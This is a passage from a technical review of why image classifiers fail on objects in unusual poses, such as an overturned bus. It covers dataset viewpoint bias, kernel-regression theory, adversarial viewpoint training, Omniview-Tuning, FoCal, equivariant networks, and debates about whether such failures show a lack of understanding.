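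| Training pictures | Tested on ImageNet3D | Tested on HANDAL | Tested on Every9D-22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet3D | 58.6% | 4.2% | 10.2% |
| HANDAL | 3.4% | 64.7% | 4.6% |
| Every9D-22M | 30.9% | 15.3% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet3D and Every9D-22M | 59.1% | 12.2% | 33.7% |

The network trained on ImageNet3D did well only on ImageNet3D, where predicting a common view is often correct. Viewpoint bias is not the only reason networks did poorly on other collections. HANDAL covers a hemisphere of directions evenly, but the network trained on it also failed elsewhere, probably because HANDAL has so few categories. The collections may also define an object's front differently. Estimating a rotation is a different task from naming an object, so the table gives little evidence of how much viewpoint bias harms a classifier.

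Madan, Pfister and colleagues found that networks trained equally on every viewpoint had no clear extra difficulty with upside-down objects. This is evidence that networks fail on unusual poses because they rarely see them in training. But the rarity of a pose doesn't explain why, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, a network trained on some categories in varied poses improves so little on the others.

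### When can a network fill in a missing pose?

Children see toys from every side but heavy furniture from only a few, yet they can still recognise an overturned table. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, studied whether networks can do something similar. They rotated handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, in equal steps through a full circle. They trained networks on every angle for nine of the ten digits, and on every angle except upright for the tenth. They repeated this with each digit as the exception.

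With eight angles, a plain fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did about as well on new pictures of familiar combinations as on their training pictures, but far worse on the upright digits missing from training. Adding more angles helped, but training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not.

To explain this, Perin and Deny used a known mathematical result. In the limit of extreme width, a network trained in the usual way gives the same answers as a simpler method called kernel regression. This method starts with a measure of similarity between two pictures, k(x, x'), which depends on the network's design and stays fixed during training. The prediction for a new picture x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training pictures:

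f(x) = w_1 k(x, x_1) + … + w_n k(x, x_n)

Training adjusts the weights so that f gives the right value for every training picture. If the two classes have the values +1 and −1, the sign of f(x) decides the label.

Four pictures are enough to show the problem. Suppose the classes are a bus (+1) and a van (−1), and each can be upright or overturned. Every picture has a similarity of 1 to itself. Let t be the similarity between the two poses of the same vehicle, and s the similarity between any picture of the bus and any picture of the van. The training pictures show the van in both poses but the bus only upright. For the overturned bus, solving for the weights gives

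f = [t(1 + t + 2s) − 2s(1 + s)] / (1 + t − 2s²)

If the training pictures had shown the van only upright too, the prediction would be (t − s) / (1 − s). The table compares the two.

| Same vehicle, other pose (t) | Other vehicle (s) | Prediction, van trained in both poses | Prediction, van trained only upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −1.01 (wrong) | −0.40 (wrong) |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.57 (right) | +0.60 (right) |
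| 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.18 (right) | +0.22 (right) |

In the first row, the overturned bus looks more like the van than like the upright bus, so the method labels it a van. The method labels the bus correctly if its two poses look more alike (second row) or if the two vehicles look less alike (third row).

Adding the picture of the overturned van made the prediction for the bus worse in every row, although the picture could have helped by showing that turning a vehicle over doesn't change its category. The method uses the picture only as one more example of a van, so it links being overturned with being a van. Ibrahim and colleagues' networks may similarly have linked unusual poses with the categories that had appeared in them.

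### The general condition

Perin and Deny's formula covers any number of poses. Imagine the pictures of both classes arranged alternately around a circle, in equal steps of rotation. In the simplest case, the similarity between two pictures depends only on how many steps apart they are. Fourier analysis can then split the pattern of similarities into frequencies, each with a strength λ. If one pose is missing from training, the gap between the correct value and the prediction is

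error = (1/λ_alt) / (average of 1/λ over all frequencies)

Here λ_alt is the strength of the fastest frequency, which alternates between the two classes at every step. The label is right if the error is below 1, that is, if 1/λ_alt is smaller than the average of 1/λ.

In the example with the bus and the van, the four strengths are 1 + t + 2s, 1 − t (twice), and 1 + t − 2s, which is λ_alt. With s = 0.5, the error falls from 2.01 at t = 0.3 to 0.43 at t = 0.8, as predicted in the table.

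The error is small when the classes differ greatly, which raises λ_alt, or when the set of poses is dense enough that the missing one closely resembles its neighbours. The poses of a round "0" are already similar because it barely changes when it turns. In both cases the network succeeds because the missing picture is similar to others with the right label, without having learned what rotation does. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their designers did not build in.

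The theory also roughly predicted how ordinary networks of limited width behaved on rotated digits. Their accuracy rose gradually as the number of angles grew, without the sudden jump one might expect if a network had learned the rule. The theory was less accurate for one type of convolutional network, which averages its responses over the whole picture. This type made only small errors on missing rotations, although its design does not guarantee that.

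The theory's assumption of a fixed similarity measure is a larger source of uncertainty. As real networks learn, they change which pictures they represent as similar, and Perin and Deny accept that some might learn symmetries this way. In their experiments, they rotate flat pictures. They expect rotation in depth to be harder still but have not extended the theory to it.

In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) trained a plain network on digits rotated by up to 72° in either direction, and its accuracy dropped sharply beyond that range. This is a simpler failure, since no digit appeared at the larger angles in training and the network could not learn about those angles from one digit and apply it to another.

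### Unseen combinations of category and viewpoint

Networks that learn their own features can do better than the theory suggests. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* arranges images in a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. It sets aside one cell from every row and every column for testing and trains networks on some of the remaining cells. The training images include every category and every viewpoint, but none of the test combinations.

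One grid contained photographs of toy vehicles in six categories, such as buses and tanks, taken from six directions. Another contained renders of five car models in street scenes, with the camera's direction divided into five ranges between 0° and 90°. The total number of training pictures stayed the same, so a training set with more combinations had fewer pictures of each.

Training on more combinations of category and viewpoint substantially improved accuracy on unseen combinations, while accuracy on familiar ones fell somewhat. These scores combine accuracy at naming the category and at identifying the viewpoint. The researchers checked that the improvement did not come simply from training views being closer to the test views. So closeness, the main reason networks succeed in Perin and Deny's theory, doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement.

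The researchers then looked for a mechanism in the networks' individual units, each of which responds more strongly to some pictures than to others. They scaled the responses from 0 to 1 and gave each unit two scores:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest response − lowest response)

Here a is the unit's average response to the category it responds to most, and b is its average response to the others. The invariance score compares the unit's responses to its top category from different viewpoints. Suppose a unit's response to a Ford Thunderbird averages 0.8 and varies between 0.7 and 0.9 across viewpoints, while its average response to other cars is 0.2. Its selectivity is 0.6 and its invariance is 0.8. The researchers combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, which here is about 0.69, and called the result specialisation. They used the same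 method to score units that respond to one viewpoint whatever the category.

As the number of training combinations rose, units became more specialised and accuracy on unseen combinations improved. Units also specialised more in networks that learned only one of the two tasks, which may be why those networks did better on unseen combinations. Both patterns are correlations, so they don't prove that specialised units caused the better accuracy. The test was also milder than turning a bus over, because the camera only moved around upright vehicles.

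### Which unseen orientations can networks handle?

In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) studied the full range of 3D rotations. They trained each network to tell apart 50 individual objects, such as 50 different aeroplanes. Between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in every orientation during training. The rest were rotated freely around one axis, but by at most about 14° in either direction around the other two. The researchers then tested the networks on this second group in the orientations missing from training, and measured accuracy separately for each region of the space of rotations.

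The networks succeeded in three kinds of missing orientation:

- those only a small turn away from one in training;
- those that looked like an in-plane rotation of one in training;
- those with a similar outline to one in training, as when an aeroplane seen from the front is turned to show its back.

To test this description, Cooper and colleagues turned it into formulas. Any difference between two orientations amounts to a single turn by an angle φ about an axis e. If c is the direction of the line of sight, and both c and e have length 1, then

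closeness = 1 − φ/180°

in-plane score = |c · e|

The second score is 1 when the turn is purely in-plane and 0 when its axis is perpendicular to the line of sight. For each orientation missing from training, the researchers took the highest value of each score across the training orientations, and did the same for matching outlines. A fitted combination of these scores correlated above 0.8 with the networks' accuracy in every condition. The pattern held for two ordinary convolutional networks, a network with feedback and a vision transformer. Pretraining on ImageNet made no meaningful difference.

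In the other missing orientations, accuracy was at or below the 2% expected from guessing. Some scores may have fallen below chance because the networks assigned these views to the fully shown objects, the only ones that had appeared at such angles. The overturned bus in the four-picture example is misclassified as a van for the same reason.

This experiment helps separate the effect of the learning process from that of the data. The partly shown objects lacked both in-plane and out-of-plane rotations in training, while the fully shown objects had both. But adding more fully shown objects mainly improved accuracy on in-plane rotations of the partly shown ones. Missing data therefore can't by itself explain why the networks handled one kind of rotation and not the other. The difficult views also contained enough information, because the networks could tell the fully shown objects apart in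 every orientation.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that networks struggle with out-of-plane rotation because it hides parts of the object. To explain the successes, they propose that a unit trained on fully shown aeroplanes might learn to respond to an aeroplane's tail at many angles. The unit would then also respond at new angles to a partly shown aeroplane with a similar tail. In support, they found that the more invariant a network's units were for fully shown objects, the more invariant they were for partly shown ones.

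The networks' success with in-plane rotation is further evidence that they can transfer more than Perin and Deny's theory allows. But the transfer was incomplete, and accuracy well above 2% can still be low. Telling one aeroplane from another is also harder than recognising that something is an aeroplane, so the failures may be less severe when a network only has to name the category.

### Do networks rely on texture instead of shape?

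In 2018, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually classified them by shape. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 typically classify by texture in 70% to 80% of these trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). The result led many researchers to consider convolutional networks biased towards texture.

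Newer work has weakened that conclusion. *Visual Anagrams* removed the texture from the background of such pictures and left the object's shape intact. This shifted ordinary networks' choices towards shape about as much as retraining on pictures with altered textures did. The measure therefore depends partly on how much texture a picture contains, not only on how well a network represents shape.

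In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour and compared the effects on people and networks, rather than making networks choose between conflicting cues. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning the shape of small parts of the picture. Modern training methods and newer designs, such as vision transformers and the convolutional network ConvNeXt, substantially reduced this reliance.

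Reliance on local shape is a more plausible explanation for these failures than reliance on texture. Turning an object can hide its most distinctive parts, and the parts that remain may resemble those of something else, as perhaps happened with Ollikka and colleagues' stretcher. Relying on texture wouldn't obviously make rotated objects harder to recognise. A school bus is the same yellow at any angle, so a network that went by paint alone should recognise an overturned one as long as its painted sides were visible.

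But local shape is unlikely to be the main cause. If it were, newer designs should classify objects in unusual poses much better than older ones do. Abbas and Deny found little difference between designs, however, and the networks Ollikka and colleagues tested, which included ConvNeXt, still did poorly on these poses.

These comparisons are indirect, because the networks also differed in training data and in other ways. A proper test would make a network rely less on local shape, keep the poses in its training pictures the same, and measure whether it lost less accuracy on rotated objects. Until someone does this, the contribution of local shape remains unknown. The grid experiments and Cooper and colleagues' work, by contrast, varied the available views under controlled conditions.

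### Do networks discard information about pose?

The image encoders of vision-language models keep some information about an object's orientation. Classifiers might lose it because they are trained to give a bus the same label from every side.

Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, tested 31 trained networks from ten families without any further training. They made 162 renders of each of 125 objects, all with known rotations. They then took another picture of the same object and ranked the renders by how closely their representations matched it. If a network's representations carry pose, the top renders should show the object at nearly the same angle. The researchers gave each render a value of

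1 − (angle between the two poses) / 180°

and compared the five highest-ranked renders with the best possible five, so that a perfect ranking scored 1. They made allowances for objects that look the same from several sides.

The average score was 0.91 when the test picture was itself a render and 0.63 when it was a photograph. The share of large errors is easier to interpret than the score, because even a random choice would score above zero. On average, about 8% of the five top-ranked renders were more than 90° from the correct pose for rendered test pictures, and 44% for photographs. The photographs were harder partly because many showed objects that were surrounded by clutter or partly hidden.

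A network can score highly on renders without a general understanding of rotation. Pictures of one object from neighbouring angles look alike, so a network that represents similar pictures similarly will rank them well. The test also compares each object only with itself, so it can't show whether turning a bus changes the representation in the same way as turning a truck.

Pose information on renders was usually strongest a little under halfway through the network, and almost never in the last layer. But it had not disappeared by the end. Even transformers trained only to name objects scored 0.84 on renders in their last layer, after a small correction using the known angles between the renders. Their failures on unusual poses therefore can't come simply from erasing all pose information. They seem to lack a way to use it when choosing a label.

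## What makes recognition hold across poses?

The simplest way to make a classifier more robust to pose is to train it on the poses it gets wrong. Alcorn and colleagues tried this with AlexNet in 2018, and most later methods are designed to fix the problems in that experiment. Some researchers instead leave the classifier unchanged and alter the image before classification, while others build a rule about rotation into the network.

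### Training on the failed poses

Alcorn and colleagues took 1,300 confidently mislabeled renders of each of their 30 objects and added them to the ImageNet photographs as 30 extra categories. They trained AlexNet on the enlarged collection, then tested it on a million random poses of each object and of each of seven new objects, which were of the same kinds as objects in the original 30. They counted an answer as correct if it was either the ordinary ImageNet label or the extra one.

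| Typical error rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Seven new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Training objects, high-confidence errors only | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| New objects, high-confidence errors only | 48.2% | 33.3% |

AlexNet learned to recognise one particular bus from almost every side, but this did little to help it recognise a different bus. The training set had only one object of each kind, so nothing in it showed which of that bus's features all buses share.

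AlexNet may also have found a shortcut. All the renders had the same grey background, which it could have used to recognise that a picture belonged to one of the 30 extra categories. After that, a crude feature such as colour might have been enough to tell 30 objects apart. Alcorn and colleagues raised both possibilities and expected that many more 3D objects would help. They could not test this because no large public collection of well-textured models existed.

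### Training against bad viewpoints that keep changing

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* introduced VIAT, a larger version of the same idea. The researchers collected ten 3D models for each of 100 ImageNet categories, trained on nine of them and tested on the tenth.

VIAT puts a search like ViewFool's inside the training loop. The training adjusts the classifier's weights W to make this sum as small as possible:

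sum over objects i of max over p_i of [average loss of W on views drawn from p_i + λ H(p_i)]

As in ViewFool, p_i is a distribution over viewpoints from which the classifier tends to misclassify object i, and the entropy term H keeps it spread out. Training alternates between searching for viewpoints that the current classifier gets wrong and updating the classifier on renders from those viewpoints. Each training batch mixes renders with ordinary photographs at a ratio of 1 to 32, so that the classifier still recognizes objects as they usually look.

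Three changes made this practical. ViewFool finds one region of bad viewpoints per object, whereas VIAT's search finds up to 15 at once. After the first round, VIAT updates the regions of only one randomly chosen object per category, because a full search for every object would take too long. Objects in a category also share their regions. Different sofas, for example, tend to fool a classifier from similar directions, so about half the time VIAT renders an object from viewpoints found for another object in its category. Without sharing, the viewpoints became less varied as training went on, and the classifier adapted too closely to the few that remained.

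The table shows accuracy on photographs from the 100 categories and on bad viewpoints found by VIAT's own search.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, bad viewpoints | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, bad viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Plus renders from ordinary viewpoints | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Plus renders from random viewpoints | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
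| VIAT, one region per object | 85.66% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 82.03% |
| VIAT, 15 regions per object | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Unlike AlexNet in the earlier experiment, these networks did much better on new objects and lost almost no accuracy on photographs. Training on random viewpoints alone produced about half of ResNet-50's improvement and most of ViT-B/16's. The extra regions added about one point here, but three to five on viewpoints found by ViewFool's search. All of these tests use viewpoints chosen for their difficulty, so they do not measure the networks' accuracy on random ones.

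VIAT also covers a limited range of poses. The researchers kept one of the camera's three angles within 30° of its starting value, and they built the neural copies from pictures taken from above the objects. The training therefore included few or no views from below, such as a bus seen from underneath.

Gains on other collections were mostly small. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet and from 64.7% to 66.0% on the Co3D videos. The gain was larger on MIRO, which shows each object from directions all around it, where accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.9%. The small gains may be because training on renders transfers poorly to photographs. They may also be because ObjectNet and Co3D contain few of the views that VIAT trains on, since Co3D's objects stay upright and many errors on ObjectNet come from clutter. MIRO's larger gain supports the second explanation, but this is weak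 evidence because it comes from only one collection.

Even a thorough search can miss a bad viewpoint. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, a longer account of VIAT, therefore add a way to guarantee that a classifier's answer holds throughout a small region. It jitters the camera at random around a viewpoint, with standard deviation σ, and averages the classifier's outputs. If the winning label has an average probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, the averaged answer cannot change within a distance of

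R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose only the yaw varies, with σ = 5°, and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Then R = 2.5° × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 6.4°. The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier and to pictures of the neural copy, not to the real object, and it does not cover large rotations.

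### Pulling an object's views together

VIAT requires a lot of computation. Training ResNet-50 with only 1,000 objects took about 400 hours on a graphics processor, and CLIP-type models are much larger. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) developed a method for such models that requires less computation and no search for viewpoints.

The researchers first assembled 4.6 million captioned pictures of about 95,000 objects, combining renders of 3D models with frames from videos of real objects. An existing vision-language model wrote the captions, but it misnamed objects seen from odd angles, the same weakness the researchers wanted to fix. They solved this by including the correct category in each caption request.

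Omniview-Tuning then trains the image encoder with two goals:

loss = caption loss + λ × (sum of distances from outlying views to the object's centre)

The caption loss is the usual CLIP objective, which brings a picture's representation close to that of its caption. The second term uses only the pictures. For each object, the method computes a weighted average of the representations of all its views, then moves the five representations furthest from that average towards it. If a chair seen from behind has a representation far from those of the chair's other views, training moves it closer to them. The method leaves CLIP's original weights unchanged and trains small added modules, which in the smallest model account for 6.6 million of the 151 million parameters.

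The table shows results for OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. ImageNet-V+ contains about 100,000 renders, ten times as many as ImageNet-V, from bad viewpoints that VIAT's search found.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 66.5% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet-V+ | 37.1% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet-V | 54.4% | 61.9% |
| OOD-CV photographs, new poses | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| MIRO | 33.0% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | 75.8% | 65.0% |
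| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and the like) | 61.0% | 50.3% |

The 22.4-point gain on ImageNet-V+ probably overstates the general improvement, because the tuning data included renders of VIAT's 3D models and ImageNet-V+ appears to show the same 1,000 objects. The gains on the other three viewpoint tests were between 2.4 and 7.5 points.

The score on ImageNet held steady, but Ruan and colleagues had mixed ImageNet's training photographs into the tuning data, so the model was partly trained for that test. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, accuracy fell by more than ten points. The largest OpenCLIP model lost less, 4.5 and 3.2 points respectively, and still gained 16.6 points on ImageNet-V+.

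A stronger starting model gained less. The largest version of MetaCLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on carefully selected data, improved by nine points on ImageNet-V+ but got slightly worse on OOD-CV's new poses (58.9% to 57.0%) and MIRO (48.1% to 46.4%). Putting a tuned encoder into the vision-language model LLaVA raised the share of ImageNet-V+ pictures whose descriptions included the right category from 20.4% to 26.4%. On OOD-CV's new poses, the share barely changed, from 46.4% to 46.5%.

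Training on the captioned views helped much more when it explicitly required different views of an object to have similar representations. With the largest OpenCLIP model, training on these views without the second term or one of the added modules raised average accuracy on the four viewpoint tests by 2.6 points. Adding that module raised the gain to 4.1 points, and adding the second term raised it to 8.9. Choosing the most outlying views made little difference. With the smallest model, average accuracy was 51.5% with random views and 52.6% with the full method.

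### Turning the object back before naming it

These methods all set during training which changes a network should tolerate. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, presented in July 2025, describes FoCal, a method that changes the picture instead of the classifier. FoCal makes many alternative views of the object, scores how typical each one looks, and gives the most typical one to the classifier.

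For rotation in depth, the steps are as follows:

1. A generative model called TRELLIS builds a 3D model of the object from the single input picture.
2. The program renders the 3D model from 60 directions.
3. Each render receives a score, called its energy, which is low for typical pictures.
4. A version of CLIP adapted to pictures without backgrounds names the render with the lowest energy.

The energy combines two measures:

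energy = γ₁ × (average label score − 0.5 × highest label score) + γ₂ × (noise-prediction error)

The first part uses label scores from CLIP and is low when one label fits much better than the rest. The second part comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. The program adds noise to a render and measures how well the generator can identify that noise, which is usually easier when the render resembles the generator's training data. γ₁ and γ₂ are the weights of the two parts.

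If two pictures of an object produce the same set of candidate views, they share the same lowest-energy candidate, so the classifier gives both the same answer. In-plane rotations produce almost exactly the same set, because the program can rotate the picture back. Rotations in depth produce only roughly the same set, because TRELLIS has to generate the surfaces that the input does not show. The classifier can also give the same wrong answer each time if the most typical-looking view is misleading.

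One test of FoCal used 3D models from the Objaverse-LVIS collection, with 36 views of each object ranked by the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. FoCal raised accuracy from 12.0% to about 62% on the worst-ranked views but lowered it somewhat on the best-ranked views.

The researchers kept only 14,789 of about 46,000 objects. They dropped those that the classifier rarely recognised from any side and those with no clear favourite among their predicted labels. TRELLIS was also trained on renders from Objaverse, the larger collection that these objects come from, so its training data may have included some of the test objects.

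As a control, choosing one of the 60 generated views at random gave 56.2% on the worst-ranked inputs, only about five points less than using the scoring to choose the most typical one. Most of the gain on these inputs therefore came from replacing a bad view with almost any other. The scoring mattered more for the best-ranked inputs, where it gave 93.3%, compared with 75.3% for a random choice.

The test on real objects used Co3D videos that contained both an easy frame and a hard one. From each video, the researchers took a frame in which the correct label had a probability below 0.3, or below 0.5 in an easier version. They then used GPT-4o mini to check that the object was sharp, complete and correctly cut out, which left about 14% of the frames in the harder version and 15% in the easier one.

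| Picture given to the classifier | Probability below 0.3 | Probability below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 5.7% | 28.5% |
| Original frame, turned in the picture plane by a random angle | 38.8% | 46.6% |
| TRELLIS's 3D model, always from the same direction | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| Most typical view of the 3D model | 49.5% | 55.3% |

Turning the frame by a random angle recovered most of the gain, although this reveals no new surface and often makes the object less upright. This is probably because the researchers had selected frames that this classifier got wrong, so almost any change would tend to help. In the harder version, FoCal beat the random turn by 10.7 points. That margin is a better estimate of what FoCal's 3D reconstruction and scoring contribute than the full 43.8-point rise.

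FoCal's results for in-plane rotation are easier to interpret, because the researchers did not choose those pictures for their difficulty. On ImageNet photographs turned by random multiples of 45°, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 67.0% to 73.9% and ResNet-50's from 49.0% to 62.4%. But it sometimes turned an upright photograph the wrong way, which lowered accuracy on upright photographs from 77.1% to 75.2% for CLIP and from 73.3% to 64.4% for ResNet-50. Suppose a share r of incoming photographs arrive turned at random and the rest upright. FoCal then helps ResNet-50 only if

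13.4 r > 8.9 (1 − r)

so r must be above about 40%. For CLIP, the threshold is about 22%. Ordinary photo collections contain far fewer rotated pictures than that, so FoCal would need a way to leave upright pictures alone. In an early trial, comparing a picture's energy with those of its two quarter turns distinguished upright pictures from others 95% of the time. Such a check would also save computing, since the 3D version takes about 13 seconds per picture.

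### Building the symmetry into the network

An equivariant network's arithmetic guarantees tolerance of in-plane rotation. A small example shows how. An ordinary convolutional network slides a filter over the picture and records how strongly each place matches it. An equivariant network for quarter turns uses four copies of the filter, turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Suppose their strongest responses to a picture are

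(0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3)

If the picture turns by 90°, each copy now responds as its neighbour did before, and the responses become

(0.3, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1)

The list of responses has shifted by one place, and this kind of regular change defines equivariance. The largest response is still 0.9, so a classifier that uses only the largest response gives the same answer for all four orientations. This holds before any training, and for objects never shown to the network in rotated form. Other angles need more copies of the filter, and the match is only approximate because pixels lie on a square grid.

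The guarantee covers rotations of the whole picture. If a bus tilts while the street behind it stays upright, rotating the original picture cannot produce the new one, so the guarantee no longer applies exactly.

Rotation in depth is a more fundamental obstacle. A cup whose handle points directly away from the camera looks identical to a beaker of the same shape without a handle. After a half turn, the cup's handle is visible and the two look different. No fixed rule can therefore convert every picture into the correct rotated view, since it would have to produce two different results from the same picture.

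The difficulty comes from having only a flat image of the object, not from 3D rotation itself. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* notes that built-in symmetry also works for 3D point clouds, where software can rotate every point directly. A depth camera would remove part of the problem, but it still wouldn't capture the far side of the object.

### Learning the transformation from examples

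A network might instead learn from examples how its internal representation should change when an object turns. Dinh and Deny tested this in February 2026 with *latent operators*, matrices that act on the representation as a rotation acts on the object.

The researchers used handwritten digits on a random checkerboard background, rotated in steps of 36°. A single-layer encoder converted each picture into 70 numbers. In the simpler version, the researchers specified the operator φ themselves. It divides the 70 numbers into seven blocks of ten and moves each number one place along within its block, with the last number moving to the first place. Each application represents a 36° turn, so ten applications return every number to its starting place, just as ten turns return the digit to upright.

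In training, the network saw two copies of a digit, turned by known numbers of steps k₁ and k₂, up to two steps either way. It applied the operator in reverse to undo each turn:

Z₁ = φ^(−k₁) f(x₁) and Z₂ = φ^(−k₂) f(x₂)

The encoder f was trained to make Z₁ and Z₂ the same, and a classifier was trained to identify the digit from Z₁. The encoder therefore had to represent digits so that shifting the values in the representation corresponded to rotating the image.

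The network receives a new picture without information about how far the digit has turned. It undoes every possible turn, compares the results with stored representations of upright digits, and classifies the result that fits best. This search resembles FoCal's, but it takes place inside the network, without making new pictures.

A digit turned by 180° is five steps from upright, well beyond the two steps used in training. The operator can still undo the turn by applying a single reverse step five times, so the method can handle angles that were absent from training. Ordinary training provides no rule for combining small turns into larger ones, which is why Perin and Deny's theory predicts failure when the missing pose looks too different from its neighbours.

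The network's accuracy stayed nearly constant through a full rotation only when it included an operator. After training on digits shifted either sideways or up and down, the network with the operator could also recognise most digits shifted both ways at once.

In a second version, the network had to learn the operator. The researchers required only that applying the operator 70 times change nothing, and did not specify that a full rotation had ten steps. This version did almost as well, although its accuracy varied slightly more from angle to angle. Training still required a record of how far each picture had turned, which ordinary photographs lack.

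Dinh and Deny state that nobody has yet shown such methods to scale to large, complex datasets outside the training range. Turning a flat digit changes its pixels in a simple way, and one layer is enough to capture the change. But they do not know how many layers rotation in depth would need, or where in a network the operator should act. They also have not proved that an operator remains accurate beyond the angles used in training, and accuracy did fall somewhat at those angles.

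The cup and the beaker are a problem for this method too, because an operator cannot recover a handle that the picture does not show. At best, it could use what the network has learned about similar objects. That may be enough to name the object, since a network can predict what the back of a bus looks like without an image of that particular bus from behind.

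## What do pose failures show about understanding?

Alcorn and colleagues drew a broad conclusion from their overturned buses. They wrote that the networks of 2018 did image classification well but were far from "true object recognition". They also called the networks' understanding of objects such as school buses "quite naive", because the networks gave the right label in only a small part of the pose space. The argument from pose failures to a lack of understanding runs as follows:

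1. Anyone who understands what a school bus is can recognise one lying on its side.
2. The classifier can't recognise a school bus lying on its side.
3. Therefore the classifier doesn't understand what a school bus is, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs comes from something less than understanding.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises. Inception-v3 had great trouble with overturned buses, but some later networks did much better on rotated objects. Abbas and Deny's best network failed on only about 15% of random poses, and Gemini 1.5 nearly matched people in the test by Ollikka and colleagues. The argument therefore applies only to particular models. It also needs a threshold for how often a network must fail, since "can't recognise" is a poor description of a network that correctly names an object in about 85% of poses.

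### What did critics of deep learning make of the overturned bus?

An image classifier labelled a school bus overturned on a snowy road as a snowplow. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus called this "a revealing mistake" and argued that such networks struggle to separate contingent features of a category from inherent ones. A snowplow ought to have a plough, but the snow that often surrounds it doesn't make it a snowplow.

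This may explain why the network chose "snowplow", but not why it failed to choose "school bus". Alcorn and colleagues' renders mostly had a plain grey background with no snow, and Inception-v3 still mislabelled most of them.

Marcus reports that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, likened the unusual poses to Picasso paintings. But unlike a Picasso, a photograph of an overturned bus shows the bus's real shape. People also recognise nearly all rotated objects when given enough time.

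Marcus asked why anyone should expect deep learning to manage everyday reasoning if it couldn't recognise objects in unusual poses. The inference is weak, because poor vision need not mean poor reasoning. Marcus (2020) notes in *The Next Decade in AI* that blind children develop rich internal models without any visual input.

In the same paper, Marcus uses the bus as an example of "pointillistic" intelligence, which works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that seem similar. He contrasts this with "deep understanding", the ability to look at any scene and answer who, what, where, why, when and how. By that standard, recognising buses in every pose wouldn't show that a classifier understands them, because a label gives only the "what".

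Marcus also gives a much simpler example of the same kind of failure, in which a network learns to copy binary numbers that all end in 0, such as 0010 and 1010. It typically copies other even numbers correctly but turns 1111 into 1110. The network doesn't apply what it has learned about the other digits to the last one, much as Ibrahim and colleagues' networks hardly applied what they had learned about pose to other categories.

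However, the training examples fit two rules equally well: "copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0". People prefer the simpler rule because they expect all the digits to work alike. Similarly, a network can't learn from photographs of upright buses alone whether a bus on its side is still a bus. That information has to come from other examples or from the network's design.

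### Is a pose failure a shortcut?

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. To illustrate, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use location instead of shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when location no longer indicated the answer.

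The moons were smaller than the stars, so a rule that counted white pixels would also have passed the ordinary test. Testing on pictures from the same source as the training pictures can't distinguish such rules from recognition by shape.

Geirhos and colleagues list object rotation among the changes that can cause a network to make wrong predictions. They also adapt a principle that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animal behaviour in 1903. In their version, nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning can adequately explain its performance. They add that this doesn't rule out networks acquiring such abilities.

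By Geirhos and colleagues' definition, any rule that works on ordinary photographs but fails on rotated objects is a shortcut. Calling a rule a shortcut therefore explains little until someone identifies the feature it relies on, as they did with location. Unusual poses may have been the misleading feature for Ibrahim and colleagues' networks, but the feature remains uncertain for ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

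A network may fail on unfamiliar poses without relying on any misleading feature. It could recognise a bus by its windows, wheels and long body, which do distinguish buses, but have learned how these look only from the side. Its knowledge of buses would then be correct but incomplete.

### Can someone know an object and still fail to recognise it?

The first premise is that anyone who understands what an object is can recognise it in an unusual pose. Studies of brain damage show that this is not always true. In 1973, the neuropsychologists Warrington and Taylor reported that patients with damage towards the back of the right hemisphere had particular trouble recognising everyday objects photographed from unconventional angles, but did much better with conventional views of the same objects.

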